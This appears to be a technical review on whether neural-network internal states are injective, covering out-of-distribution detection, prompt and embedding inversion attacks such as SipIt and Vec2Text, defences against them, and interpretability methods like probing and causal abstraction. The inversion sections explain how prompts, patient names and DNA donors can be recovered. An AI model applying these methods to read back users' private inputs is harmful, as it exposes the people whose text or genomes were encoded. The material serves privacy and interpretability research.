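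The argument is weaker for unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the last layer maps an unfamiliar input onto training examples whose values all agree. That layer has a small variance, say 1, while an early layer that still separates the input from the training data might have a variance of 9. With equal weights, the combined variance is again 1.8, and the collapsed layer mostly determines the ensemble's prediction. Basing the weights on the variances, as Jimenez and Katzfuss do, could make this worse by giving the collapsed layer even more influence.

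Their main results measure accuracy on ordinary test data. They applied the ensemble to Chemformer, a transformer pretrained on 100 million molecules written as text and adapted to predict chemical properties. With 200 to 400 neighbours per prediction, the typical error fell from 0.57 to 0.35 for solubility in water, from 2.23 to 1.32 for the energy of dissolving, and from 0.73 to 0.61 for solubility in fats. On four standard regression datasets, the ensemble's error was smaller than the original network's on two and slightly larger on the other two. So earlier layers hold useful information that the final prediction does not use, but these tests do not measure how well the method detects unfamiliar inputs.

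The neighbours can also help explain a mistake. When a network for handwritten digits misclassified a 9 as a 5, the nearest neighbours of that 9 were all nines at one hidden layer but a mixture of nines and fives at the next. The 9 was also two to five times as far from its neighbours as a correctly classified digit. These comparisons require keeping the training data, which may be impossible if the data are private.

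### Choosing a layer by how far its classes have collapsed

For classifiers, Jimenez and Katzfuss developed probabilistic skip connections, which usually use one layer, or two neighbouring ones in borderline cases. For every layer, they calculate the ratio of within-class to total variance and the accuracy of assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean. They choose the layer with the highest accuracy among those whose variance ratio is above 0.2. They want a layer that already separates the classes but does not yet place images of the same class too close together.

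The chosen layer can output many numbers per image (131,072 in a ResNet50 for CIFAR-10), so the method first compresses them to a much shorter vector. It then fits a normal distribution to each class, as DDU does, and trains a new linear classifier on the compressed features.

In the same measurements, the variance ratio in a normally trained ResNet50 fell below 0.2 well before the final layer, but with spectral normalisation it stayed above 0.2 until that layer. This happened even though the limit of 3 did not guarantee a lower bound. Spectral normalisation also made the nearest-mean rule less accurate at all but the last two layers, which suggests it postpones the separation of the classes as well as their collapse.

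Jimenez and Katzfuss tested the method on networks trained on clear and ambiguous handwritten digits. The networks had to distinguish digits from pictures of clothing, which tests epistemic uncertainty, and ambiguous digits from clear ones, which tests aleatoric uncertainty. The table gives the AUROC for both tasks.

| Network | Clothing or digit | Ambiguous or clear digit |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
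| ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| ResNet-18 with earlier layer | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| VGG-16 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| VGG-16 with earlier layer | 1.00 | 0.95 |

For ResNet-18, the clothing test was too easy to show any benefit, since the ordinary network already scored 0.99. VGG-16 did improve, from 0.93 to 1.00, and it has no skip connections, so spectral normalisation could not have provided the usual guarantee. Both remedies made it harder to recognise ambiguous digits. (The paper's supplement says that the earlier layer improved this for VGG-16, but the scores show a drop from 0.98 to 0.95.)

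On CIFAR-10, using an earlier layer of a Wide ResNet reduced the calibration error from 0.023 to 0.005, while accuracy fell from 96.0% to 95.8%. Spectral normalisation left the calibration error almost unchanged, at 0.022. These figures are averages over ten runs, but again cover only familiar images.

The threshold of 0.2 is a rule of thumb, and the ratio measures how spread out each class's training images are, not where unfamiliar inputs land. A layer could keep each class widely spread and still map trucks onto dogs, or squeeze each class almost to a point and keep trucks far from all of them. The ratio is a reasonable way to choose which layer to try first, but that layer still has to be tested on unfamiliar inputs.

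### Does tightening the classes hurt detection?

Tight classes could make unfamiliar inputs easier or harder to detect. Unfamiliar inputs are easier to detect if each class occupies a tiny region and they land elsewhere. But if the network tightens the classes by ignoring more differences between inputs, more of the unfamiliar ones may land inside those regions.

Ray (2026) tested this in *Don't Collapse Your Features* by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with CenterLoss, an extra training term that pulls the features of each class towards a common centre. The detector combined features from a middle layer and the last stage, scaled them to length 1 and measured their Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class mean. This distance counts a deviation as larger in directions where the training features vary less. A small extra network turned this distance and two other measures into a final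 score.

The unfamiliar images were house numbers, photographs from other object classes, and random noise. CenterLoss lowered the average AUROC from 0.9483 to 0.9366 and made all three groups of images harder to detect. It raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 slightly, from 93.1% to 93.4%.

Ray concludes that CenterLoss significantly degrades detection, but this comparison used a single random seed. Ray repeated only the version with CenterLoss, and its average AUROC ranged from 0.921 to 0.945 over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.0085. The single result without CenterLoss is higher than all five, which makes the claim plausible. However, the two versions differ by only about 1.4 standard deviations, and the variation without CenterLoss is unknown.

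Ray suggests that CenterLoss compresses the space between classes or makes the Mahalanobis distance unreliable, but tests neither explanation. Using only the last stage's features lowered the average from 0.9366 to 0.9270, which is consistent with earlier layers holding useful information. But this difference is also about as large as the variation between seeds.

The paper also misreads one of its own results. The small extra network had learned from examples of house numbers and noise. When it was trained without the house numbers, the average score rose slightly, from 0.9366 to 0.9377, and the score on new house numbers rose from 0.9163 to 0.9222. Ray reports that detection got worse and that the score on new house numbers fell to 0.8914, but that figure is the score on photographs from other object classes.

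Other recent papers disagree about whether neural collapse is harmful. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that collapse helps classification but concentrates the features in so few directions that detectors miss simple geometric structures. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes a detector that uses collapse. In a collapsed classifier, the features of a familiar image point in nearly the same direction as the weights of its class, so the detector treats poor alignment as a sign that the image is unfamiliar.

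They also disagree about what Haas and colleagues (2022) found. According to *Beyond the Class Subspace*, features close to neural collapse made unfamiliar inputs harder to separate, and scaling the features to length 1 partly fixed this. According to Ray, the same scaling made neural collapse happen earlier and improved detection. The title of Haas and colleagues' paper links neural collapse with improved detection, which fits Ray's description better. If that description is right, tighter classes are not harmful in themselves, and the damage in Ray's experiment may depend on how CenterLoss tightens them. Ray's detector cannot settle this, because it scales the features for the distance calculation only after training, too late to affect how the classes form.

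## Can the input be read back from a hidden state?

The injectivity theorem guarantees that a given hidden state can come from only one prompt, but finding that prompt may still be impractical. GPT-2 accepts about 10⁹⁴ different prompts of 20 tokens, far too many to run through the model one by one. A method that finds the prompt from exact states may also fail if the states are noisy or some are missing, and the theorem doesn't establish how much noise or missing data a method can tolerate.

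### Recovering one token at a time

SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, recovers a prompt from its hidden states at one layer. It needs the model's weights and the state at every position. In a decoder-only model, the state at each position depends only on the token there and the tokens before it. SipIt can therefore work from left to right, trying candidates for each token until one reproduces the observed state at that position.

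Suppose a toy model has three tokens, a, b and c, with the values 1, 2 and 3. The state at each position is the token's value plus half the previous state. Someone observes the states 3, 2.5 and 3.25.

1. At the first position, a, b and c would give 1, 2 and 3, so the token is c.
2. Half the previous state is now 1.5. The token a would give 2.5, which matches.
3. Half the previous state is now 1.25. The token a would give 2.25, which is wrong, but b would give 3.25. The prompt is "c a b".

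This took six trials, although there are 27 possible three-token prompts. The state 2.5 alone would not have identified the first two tokens, because "a b" also ends in 2.5. SipIt avoids this ambiguity because it has already recovered the c. It only requires different next tokens to give different states after the same beginning, which is a weaker condition than requiring every prompt to have a different last-token state.

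In the worst case, SipIt tries every token in the vocabulary at every position, so the number of trials is the prompt length times the vocabulary size. For a 20-token prompt in GPT-2, that is about a million. Each trial requires running the model, so the total time also depends on the model's size.

SipIt can also tolerate some noise. In the toy model, the candidates' states are always 1 apart, so the nearest one is correct as long as the error is below 0.5. In general, Nikolaou and colleagues prove that SipIt recovers the prompt if the error at each position is less than half the smallest distance between any two candidates' states at that position. But the injectivity theorem gives no minimum for that distance, so we can't use the proof to determine how much noise a particular model allows.

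### How well the search works

SipIt rarely needs the worst-case number of trials, because it uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. It treats the unknown token's embedding as a freely adjustable vector and moves it to bring the predicted state closer to the observed one. It then tries the nearest real token and, if that fails, rules it out and continues.

Nikolaou and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens each; 90 were meaningful sentences and 10 were random tokens. SipIt recovered every prompt exactly, in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order also recovered them all but took 3,890 seconds. An older gradient method, HardPrompts, took even longer and recovered none.

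Nikolaou and colleagues then tested SipIt on two larger models with 4-bit (FP4) weights, using 50 prompts of 10 tokens. It again recovered every prompt, taking 112 seconds on average for Mistral-7B and 549 for Llama-3.1-8B. For each token, it tried only about 0.2% of the vocabulary, or roughly 60 candidates for Mistral and 270 for Llama. The result shows that SipIt works on 4-bit models. They also present it as evidence that SipIt tolerates noise, but it isn't if the search ran the same 4-bit model that produced the hidden states, because the correct token would still match exactly.

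*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes a similar search that adjusts the vector for hundreds of steps before choosing any token, then tests the nearest tokens in order. With up to 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidates per token, it recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small's last layer. With 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, it recovered 97.5%. The paper attributes the improvement to the larger number of candidates, but the extra steps also helped, since 2,000 steps with the original 2,000 candidates recovered about 84%.

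SipIt was faster and more accurate than the other method on the same 100 prompts. It recovered all of them, taking 0.65 seconds per token, while the more accurate version of the other method recovered 96% and took 30.6 seconds per token.

The slower method most often failed on common tokens such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma, whose embeddings lie close to many others. Names, technical terms and digits were easier to recover, and these are often the sensitive parts of a text. An attacker can tell when a recovery has failed, because feeding the chosen tokens back into the model does not reproduce the observed states. By the end of a prompt, the mismatch between the reproduced and observed states was about ten orders of magnitude larger for failed recoveries than for exact ones.

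Much longer prompts are also recoverable, though less exactly. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) searched for input vectors that reproduced the states of a middle layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then replaced each vector with the nearest token. For a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens, the result had a token F1 of 86.88 out of 100. This score combines the share of original tokens that were recovered with the share of tokens in the output that were correct. For attacks without access to the weights, they trained a second model to translate states into text, which scored 81.6 on prompts of about 1,000 tokens.

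### When only the last state is available

All of these attacks use the states at every position. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery of a prompt from its last-token state to future work. Some later papers are imprecise about this; *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, for example, describes SipIt as working from the last-token state alone.

In that paper's experiments, a network trained to reconstruct 32-token prompts from GPT-2 Small's hidden states at every position recovered 94% of the prompts exactly. Another network, trained on only the hidden state at the last position, recovered none exactly and got 7.8% of the tokens right.

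Zhao, He and colleagues (2025), in *Rep2Text*, recovered more from a single state. They trained a small network to convert the state into vectors that a language model could read like word embeddings and use to reconstruct the text. This recovered about half the tokens in 16-token Wikipedia passages. As a control, they trained the system on states paired with unrelated texts. That version did much worse, so the language model was not just guessing plausible sentences.

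Recovery got worse as the text got longer. For Llama-3.1-8B, a word-overlap score fell from about 0.60 with 8 tokens to 0.36 with 64, although the recovered text usually kept the topic. In one example, a list of films submitted to the 37th Academy Awards became a list for the 80th, and its 18 films became 14. These errors do not prove that the state had lost the correct numbers, since a better decoder might find them.

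### Reading text embeddings

A text embedding represents a passage as a single vector, so that a search system can find passages with similar meanings. Many companies store these vectors in databases run by someone else. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) showed that someone with access to the embedding model can often recover a passage from its vector.

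The Vec2Text method starts with a network that produces a first guess at the text from its embedding. The method then embeds the guess. A second network takes the guess and both embeddings, and uses the difference between the embeddings to produce a better guess. This process repeats. For 32-token Wikipedia passages, none of the first guesses matched the original exactly. After 50 rounds, 40.6% did, and keeping several candidate texts in each round raised this to 92%.

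With an OpenAI embedding model, Vec2Text recovered 60.9% of passages of about 32 tokens exactly, but only 8% of those of about 81 tokens. An inexact recovery can still reveal private facts. From embeddings of hospital notes with invented names, Vec2Text recovered 26% of the notes exactly but 89% of the full names.

Morris and colleagues assumed, without proof, that different texts share an embedding too rarely to matter. The theorem about decoder-only models doesn't cover the encoder they used for the Wikipedia test, and Vec2Text isn't guaranteed to succeed.

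Vec2Text can also recover text from newer commercial embeddings. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters, with at most five rounds of correction. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, Vec2Text recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones, ignoring capitalization. Many of the health-related ones may have been easy to guess because they began with stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of". The study used one training run per model, so it doesn't establish which embedding model is safest.

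### Identifying people from DNA embeddings

DNA models turn a stretch of DNA into vectors, which researchers often average into one embedding that they can share instead of the sequence. Kreuer, Ouaari and Pfeifer (*How Private Are DNA Embeddings?*, 2026) tested whether this protects the privacy of the people the DNA came from. They first compared all pairs among 2,000 sampled sequences and found that no two had the same embedding, though as they note, this doesn't show that anyone could recover the sequences in practice.

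They then trained decoders for three models. The table shows the average similarity between the recovered and original sequences, based on how many letters one would have to insert, delete or replace. Random guessing scores between 0.34 and 0.44, depending on the length.

| DNA model | 10 letters | 100 letters |
|---|---|---|
| Nucleotide Transformer v2 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| Evo 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| DNABERT-2 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

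Decoding from Evo 2 was unusually poor for 10-letter inputs but almost perfect for 15-letter ones. DNABERT-2 was the hardest to decode at most lengths, even though none of its sampled embeddings collided.

Imperfect reconstructions were still enough to identify people, because the little evidence in each one adds up. Kreuer and colleagues took embeddings of 25-letter stretches of DNA from both of a person's chromosome copies, decoded them and looked for the closest match among 1,000 people. When they knew where each stretch came from and chose places where people commonly differ, 32 stretches were enough to identify the right person at least 99% of the time with Evo 2 and Nucleotide Transformer v2 embeddings, compared with 256 for DNABERT-2.

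When the stretches of DNA came from randomly chosen places, the attack needed 512 of them for the two easier models and 4,096 for DNABERT-2. If the attacker also had to work out where the stretches came from, DNABERT-2's reconstructions were too poor to identify people reliably. The person was always among the 1,000 candidates, so these tests do not measure how often the attack would falsely match someone who was not among them.

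### When hidden states amount to user text

Hidden states can leave a user's control. A phone may run a model's first layers and send the resulting states to a server, which runs the rest. A company may also let an outside auditor inspect states for signs of false answers or attempts to bypass safety rules. Dong and colleagues consider both situations and show that sending states from deeper layers does not protect the input from being read back.

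Nikolaou and colleagues argue that stored or transmitted hidden states should have the same legal protection as the prompts. In 2024, Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that a language model's parameters are not personal data. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that the commissioner's argument concerned training data, not the states a model computes from a user's prompt.

The evidence that an input can be read back is strongest when someone has the states at every position and access to the model, since exact recovery is then practical for short prompts. A single state usually reveals less of the wording, but it may still be enough to identify the prompt from a list of candidates or to reveal a patient's name.

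### Defences that fool only one attacker

One defence is to change the states before sending them. Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh (2026) tried this in *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* with residual adapters, small networks that add a learned change g(h) to each state h. Training the adapters against an attacker lowered its accuracy to about 50%, but a new attacker trained on the altered states recovered over 85% of the tokens.

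The adapters had disguised the information without removing it. If the map from h to h + g(h) is injective, an attacker who knows the adapter can in principle undo it. As with the residual layers discussed earlier, this is guaranteed if g multiplies distances by at most some factor below 1. In terms of mutual information,

I(h + g(h); x) = I(h; x),

where x is the prompt. The change may make the states harder for a particular attacker to read, but it leaves just as much to be read.

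Noise can fail in a similar way. In one experiment from *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, an attacker had to identify which of 500 candidate prompts had produced a noisy hidden state of Mistral-7B. The defence concentrated its noise in directions where prompts differ a lot but the model's predictions change little. An attacker who chose the nearest candidate was right 7% of the time against this noise, and 93–95% of the time against other kinds of noise that disturbed the predictions equally.

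But an attacker who knew which directions contained the noise could ignore them and was right every time. For example, if a defence adds heavy noise only to the second coordinate of a two-coordinate state, an attacker can compare the first coordinate alone.

### Losing information on purpose

Merging prompts, such as "I have diabetes" and "I have asthma", offers protection that no clever attacker can undo. Noorbakhsh and colleagues express the general limit with a standard result from information theory. If all prompts are equally likely, then

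chance of recovering the whole prompt ≤ (I + 1) / log₂(number of prompts),

where I is the number of bits the states reveal about the prompt. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 contain about 150 bits. If the states reveal 74 of them, no attack can succeed more than about half the time. If every prompt has its own state, they reveal all 150, and the limit offers no protection.

Noorbakhsh and colleagues replaced the residual adapters with bottleneck adapters to remove information. These compress each state to a few hundred numbers and then expand it, with no skip path around them. Training penalised both successful attacks and poor next-token predictions.

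The table compares defences for Llama-2-7B when a phone runs the first four layers. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

| Defence | Tokens recovered, airline reviews | Perplexity | Tokens recovered, legal documents | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 32.9 | 94.7% | 10.0 |
| Weak noise | 76.4% | 46.0 | 89.4% | 12.3 |
| Strong noise | 17.2% | 2,537 | 56.2% | 903 |
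| Keeping the 256 main directions | 87.2% | 46.5 | 94.6% | 12.1 |
| Bottleneck adapters with 256 numbers | 63.4% | 90.1 | 53.8% | 11.9 |

The figures for the bottleneck adapters come from the paper's test with a fresh attacker. The paper's comparison of defences lists 50.8% and 51.2% instead, but elsewhere the paper gives these as the results for the attacker used in training.

Noorbakhsh and colleagues argue that the bottleneck works because a map to fewer dimensions cannot be injective. That is true on the whole space, but such a map can still be injective on a finite set, such as all possible prompts. A bottleneck of 256 numbers is also not especially narrow. At 16 bits each, they hold 4,096 bits per position, while a token needs only about 15. Keeping only the 256 main directions hardly reduced the attacker's success. The protection must therefore come mostly from what the adapters learned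 to discard or shrink, and a stronger attacker might recover some of it.

The adapters hid distinctive words better than common ones. At the strongest setting, the attacker still recovered 88–99% of common words and punctuation, but only 54–58% of the other tokens, which are the potentially sensitive ones. At the weakest setting, it recovered 85–89% of those tokens, so the stronger setting gives useful but incomplete protection.

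*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* tests the trade-off for random noise more systematically, using 1,536 settings of Gaussian noise on last-token states from five models. The attacker knew the noise settings and had up to 50,000 candidate prompts. No setting kept the model's top prediction unchanged at least half the time and also limited the attacker's success rate to half or less. The most reliable defence added more noise to coordinates that mattered less for prediction. At high noise levels, it reduced the attacker's success rate to 0.1% or less in every layer tested, but the model's predictions then rarely stayed the same.

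The paper also proves that if such noise may disturb predictions only by a fixed amount, some difference between states always becomes easier to detect as the states get wider. But that difference need not occur between the states of two real prompts, so the proof alone does not explain the empty middle.

Changing the model gave a better balance than adding noise alone. The paper introduces a split-memory transformer, which makes its predictions from a narrow part of each state and keeps other information in a wider part. A defence can then add noise mainly where it does little harm to the predictions. Versions with about 90 million parameters reached the region that noise alone could not, but their perplexity was roughly five to six times that of an ordinary model of the same size. The measure of usefulness doesn't reflect this increase, because it compares each model's noisy predictions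 only with its own noise-free ones.

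## What do interpretability methods assume about distinct internal states?

Recovering a prompt from a hidden state shows how much information the state holds, but not which parts the model uses. Interpretability researchers need to know both to work out how a network reaches its answers. If every input has its own state, any property of the input can in principle be recovered from that state, so finding a property there is weak evidence that the network uses it.

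### What a probe can show

Researchers often train a small model, called a probe, to read a property from a representation, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural.

If a network is injective up to layer k, the representation eₖ(x) determines the input x. For any property p, some probe can therefore recover x from the representation and compute p(x) correctly, even if p is as irrelevant as whether the prompt has an even number of letters. Such a probe also exists for transformers with random weights, since they are almost surely injective. So if probes can be arbitrarily complex, a probe's success is not evidence of what the network has learned.

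Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a property that a probe can read but the model cannot use. They imagine adding one neuron to a copy of a language model. The neuron is −1 if the subject of the sentence is masculine and +1 if it is feminine. It has no outgoing connections, so the copy always gives the same output as the original, but a probe could read the gender perfectly from this neuron.

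Collisions limit the accuracy of any probe, but only for properties on which the colliding inputs differ. In the earlier clock example, the embedding recorded only the remainder of each hour after division by 4, so the twelve hours shared four states. A probe gives one answer per state, so it can correctly identify at most four of the twelve hours. It can still distinguish odd hours from even ones without error, because hours that share a state, such as 1, 5 and 9, are either all odd or all even.

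A probe's failure does not prove a collision, because the probe may be too weak. Researchers therefore have to decide how complex a probe may be. Even a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum and compares it with a threshold, can fit any yes-or-no labels for 769 typical points in a space of 768 dimensions. Testing the probe on new inputs guards against this. Other proposals compare the probe with one trained on arbitrary labels, or weigh its accuracy against its complexity. Sutter and colleagues revive the question in their 2025 paper *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* and say the debate was never settled.

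In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) adopt three conditions for saying that part of a network represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the network must use that information for its task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. Injectivity guarantees that the full state carries the information, but not that the network uses it.

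### Swapping part of a computation

Researchers can test whether a network uses a piece of information by changing that information and seeing what happens to the output. In causal abstraction, which makes this test precise, a network implements an algorithm if changing parts of its internal state has the same effect as changing the matching variables in the algorithm.

The usual test is an interchange intervention, which takes a value computed for one input (the source) and inserts it into the computation for another (the base). For example, an algorithm for adding two-digit numbers might add the ones digits, record whether there is a carry, and add the carry to the sum of the tens digits.

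1. The base is 27 + 64. The ones digits add up to 11, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 91.
2. The source is 18 + 11. The ones digits add up to 9, so the carry is 0 and the answer is 29.
3. Inserting the source's carry into the base leaves the ones digit at 1 but lowers the tens digit to 8. The algorithm's answer changes from 91 to 81.

The researchers then run the network on both sums. In the base's state, they replace the part that supposedly holds the carry with the same part of the source's state. If the network implements the algorithm, it should now answer 81 as well. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

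The carry might not be stored in a single neuron, so researchers first apply an alignment map φ, a reversible function that expresses the state in new coordinates. They replace some of the base state's new coordinates with the source state's, then apply φ⁻¹ to return to the original coordinates. For example, suppose φ turns the activations a and b of two neurons into a + b and a − b. The base state (3, 1) becomes (4, 2), and the source state (2, 6) becomes (8, −4). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (8, 2), which φ⁻¹ turns into (5, 3). The network continues from (5, 3), a state that neither input produced.

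A method called distributed alignment search learns φ by gradient descent, adjusting it until the swaps give the algorithm's answers. Most researchers have allowed only linear maps, and often only rotations, although the definition of causal abstraction does not require this.

### Why any algorithm can fit any network

Sutter and colleagues proved that without such a restriction the test is empty. Their Theorem 1 makes five assumptions:

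1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text and digital images.
2. The network is injective on these inputs at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has at least one state from which the remaining layers produce that answer, without a tie.
4. The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
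5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm that solves the task passes the causal abstraction test, as long as the swaps use only values that some input or an earlier swap can produce.

The proof constructs φ layer by layer. φ gives each state that an actual input produces its own number in every coordinate. This is possible because there are countably many inputs but uncountably many real numbers. Suppose we assign the carry to the first coordinate, which might be 0.31 for 27 + 64 and 0.74 for 18 + 11. Since 0.74 belongs to only one sum, it determines that sum's carry and every other variable an algorithm could compute from the sum.

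After a swap, the first coordinate identifies the source and the remaining ones identify the base. No real input produces this mixture, so we can choose freely which unused state φ⁻¹ returns for it. By the third assumption, some states make the network output 81, and we choose one of those. We have thus built the right answer into φ⁻¹, and the network only outputs it. If a different algorithm required 17 after the same swap, we could build a φ that produces 17.

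The proof uses injectivity to make each coordinate identify a single input. It relies on injectivity again when an algorithm has variables at several layers, because later layers must still contain the values of earlier variables and must keep the new states created by swaps distinct. Injectivity on real inputs does not guarantee that the swapped states stay distinct, so for such algorithms the proof also requires each layer map to be injective on those states.

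Geiger and colleagues connect the theorem to an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system implements any computation. Later philosophers hoped to avoid this conclusion by requiring the parts of the system to have the right causal relations. Theorem 1 shows that this requirement is not enough if the mapping between system and computation can be arbitrarily complex.

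### Which alignments a collision rules out

If a layer gives two inputs the same state, some algorithms cannot be aligned with it, however complex φ is. Suppose a network gives 27 + 64 and 41 + 50 the same state at some layer, which it can do without error because both sums equal 91. The first sum has a carry and the second does not. Using the carry from 27 + 64 in the base 18 + 11 should change the answer from 29 to 39, while using the carry from 41 + 50 should leave it at 29. But both swaps insert the same numbers, so the network gives the same answer each time. At least one of those answers must be wrong, so the carry cannot be aligned with this layer.

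If the layer instead merged 27 + 64 with 28 + 63, the alignment would still hold, because both sums have a carry and both change from 91 to 81 without it.

In general, inputs that share a state must be interchangeable in the algorithm. They must have the same effect on every base when used as sources, and respond the same way to every source when used as bases. For variables stored at a single layer, this condition is also sufficient, because the construction can treat the merged inputs as one. At the limit of neural collapse, all inputs of a class have the same state, so only variables that depend solely on the class can be aligned with the collapsed layer.

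Near-collisions don't rule anything out in principle, but they make φ harder to learn. Sutter and colleagues found this in a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons. The network took four short vectors and had to decide whether the first pair and the last pair were either both equal or both unequal. They compared 1.28 million inputs with a random 10,000 of them and found no collisions. The table shows the smallest distances, averaged over ten repetitions.

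| State | Pairs of inputs that agree on both equalities | Pairs that differ on at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.085 | 0.16 |
| Layer 1 | 0.00057 | 0.011 |
| Layer 2 | 0.00045 | 0.012 |
| Layer 3 | 0.00033 | 0.015 |

The network gave different internal states to inputs with the same equalities, but some of those states were very close together. An algorithm that stores the whole first vector depends on these small differences. Its intervention accuracy stayed around 50%, no better than guessing, even with a complex φ. When the researchers trained φ on only 1,000 examples, accuracy on those examples rose above 99%. They conclude that the information is there but that their φ was too simple to extract it for all inputs.

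### Aligning algorithms with networks that cannot use them

Theorem 1 proves that a suitable φ exists, but not that it can be found. To test whether φ can be learned, Sutter and colleagues compared linear maps with non-linear maps built from reversible networks.

One algorithm tested on the equality task computes the two equalities separately and then compares them. With a linear map φ, intervention accuracy fell sharply at the third layer, which would suggest that the network no longer stores the equalities there in a usable form. With a non-linear φ, accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer. The most complex maps also reached over 80% accuracy on networks with random weights, which the theorem does not cover because they do not solve the task.

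Sutter and colleagues also tested networks whose algorithm was known. They trained each network to compute the logical formula (A and B) or (B and C) by storing the intermediate values of one of two algorithms. One algorithm computes the two bracketed parts first, and the other first computes B and (A or C). At the second layer, a linear φ gave nearly perfect accuracy for the algorithm in use and about 65–75% for the other. With a non-linear φ, the difference almost disappeared.

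They then tested Pythia, a family of language models, on prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The correct continuation is "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the person giving the object is the first or the second one named. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned this task. Yet a non-linear φ aligned the algorithm almost perfectly with randomly initialised models of all four sizes, from 31 million parameters up.

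Alignment was less accurate for the two smallest models after training than before it. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the states of small models point in increasingly similar directions late in training, which makes the differences between prompts harder for φ to use. If so, near-collisions would again be the cause, but the researchers did not test this.

They also followed the largest model through training. The model began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps, but the most complex φ gave nearly perfect alignment from the start. The accuracy of a linear φ rose roughly along with the model's but was sometimes higher, so even a linear φ may partly learn the task itself.

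In these tests, the training and test sentences used the same names. When the test sentences used entirely different names, the non-linear φ no longer worked for the random 410-million-parameter model. The paper's discussion presents this as a general failure to generalise, but its appendix shows that for the trained model, the non-linear φ still aligned perfectly and the linear one reasonably well.

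### Would linear maps solve the problem?

These results seem to favour allowing only linear maps, which could tell the two logical algorithms apart and mostly failed on random networks. But this restriction assumes that networks store the relevant variables linearly. Geiger and colleagues know of no variable shown to be stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model, though there are examples in small recurrent networks. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear view but say they cannot justify it formally.

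*Parasite Features*, by members of the same group, shows that linear maps can mislead too. Suppose one direction in a model's states separates the inputs by some property, and an unrelated direction controls the output. A linear map can connect the two so that swapping the property changes the output, even though the model never uses one to set the other. The paper calls this a parasite feature.

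For example, let a state consist of two numbers, g and n. The first is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one, and the model ignores it. The second controls the verb, which is plural if n is above zero. All the sentences have singular subjects, so n is always −1. Now use the linear map

φ(g, n) = (g, n − g).

φ maps the state of the base, "the man", from (−1, −1) to (−1, 0), and the state of the source, "the woman", from (1, −1) to (1, −2). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (1, 0), which φ⁻¹ maps to (1, 1). Since n is now positive, the model produces a plural verb. The swap makes it look as if the model follows the absurd rule that women take plural verbs.

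A 45-degree rotation would also link the two directions, but it would raise n only from −1 to 0, which is not enough. The linear map succeeds because it can stretch as well as rotate. However, the paper proves that under stricter conditions even a rotation can produce a parasite feature.

Theorem 1 requires only distinct states, but this construction also requires the two groups of inputs to lie far enough apart compared with the spread within each group. Otherwise, a map that stretches the difference between groups enough to change the output would also stretch the differences within a group, and replacing one masculine subject with another could change the verb.

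Sutter and colleagues found parasite features in real models. In Pythia-1B, a map that rotates the state and then applies a linear function to two coordinates made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. They used the same kind of map on Llama-3.1-8B to look for the carry in two-digit addition, which earlier researchers had failed to find with rotations alone. The swaps worked this time, but within the two coordinates, sums with and without a carry differed along one direction, and the answer changed along a perpendicular one.

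The researchers then removed both coordinates from the model's state. Its accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing two random directions. So the model hardly needs these coordinates to add, even though they can change its answer. The test is not conclusive, because other parts of a model can sometimes make up for a missing one. As a check, the researchers applied the same method to subject-verb agreement and found that the direction separating the inputs also controlled the output.

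### Requiring explanations to generalise

Geiger and colleagues accept Theorem 1 but draw a different conclusion. They regard causal abstraction as a minimal definition of implementing an algorithm. A claim that a system implements an algorithm can meet this definition without being a good explanation. A good explanation should also predict what the system does with new inputs.

They give the example of a child who can tell whether two shapes match in the same way as two faces do. If the child does this by comparing the two relations, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails, the algorithm described only the answers to the original questions, not the child's general ability. They also cite experiments in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models would handle altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in a different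 currency.

The Pythia experiment supports this approach, since new names exposed the false alignment with a random model. Ordinary test data are not enough, because the non-linear maps that fitted both logical algorithms also fitted them on fresh examples, and the parasite features worked on sentences outside the training set. A useful test has to change something that the proposed algorithm treats as irrelevant, such as the names, and check whether the alignment still holds, though two algorithms may both pass even then.

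### States that no prompt produces

Activation steering also changes a network's states, by adding a vector to them while the model runs. Researchers often compute this vector as a difference of means. For example, to make a chat model refuse more or less often, they average its states for prompts it refuses and subtract the average for prompts it answers. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* proves that almost surely no prompt could produce the steered states.

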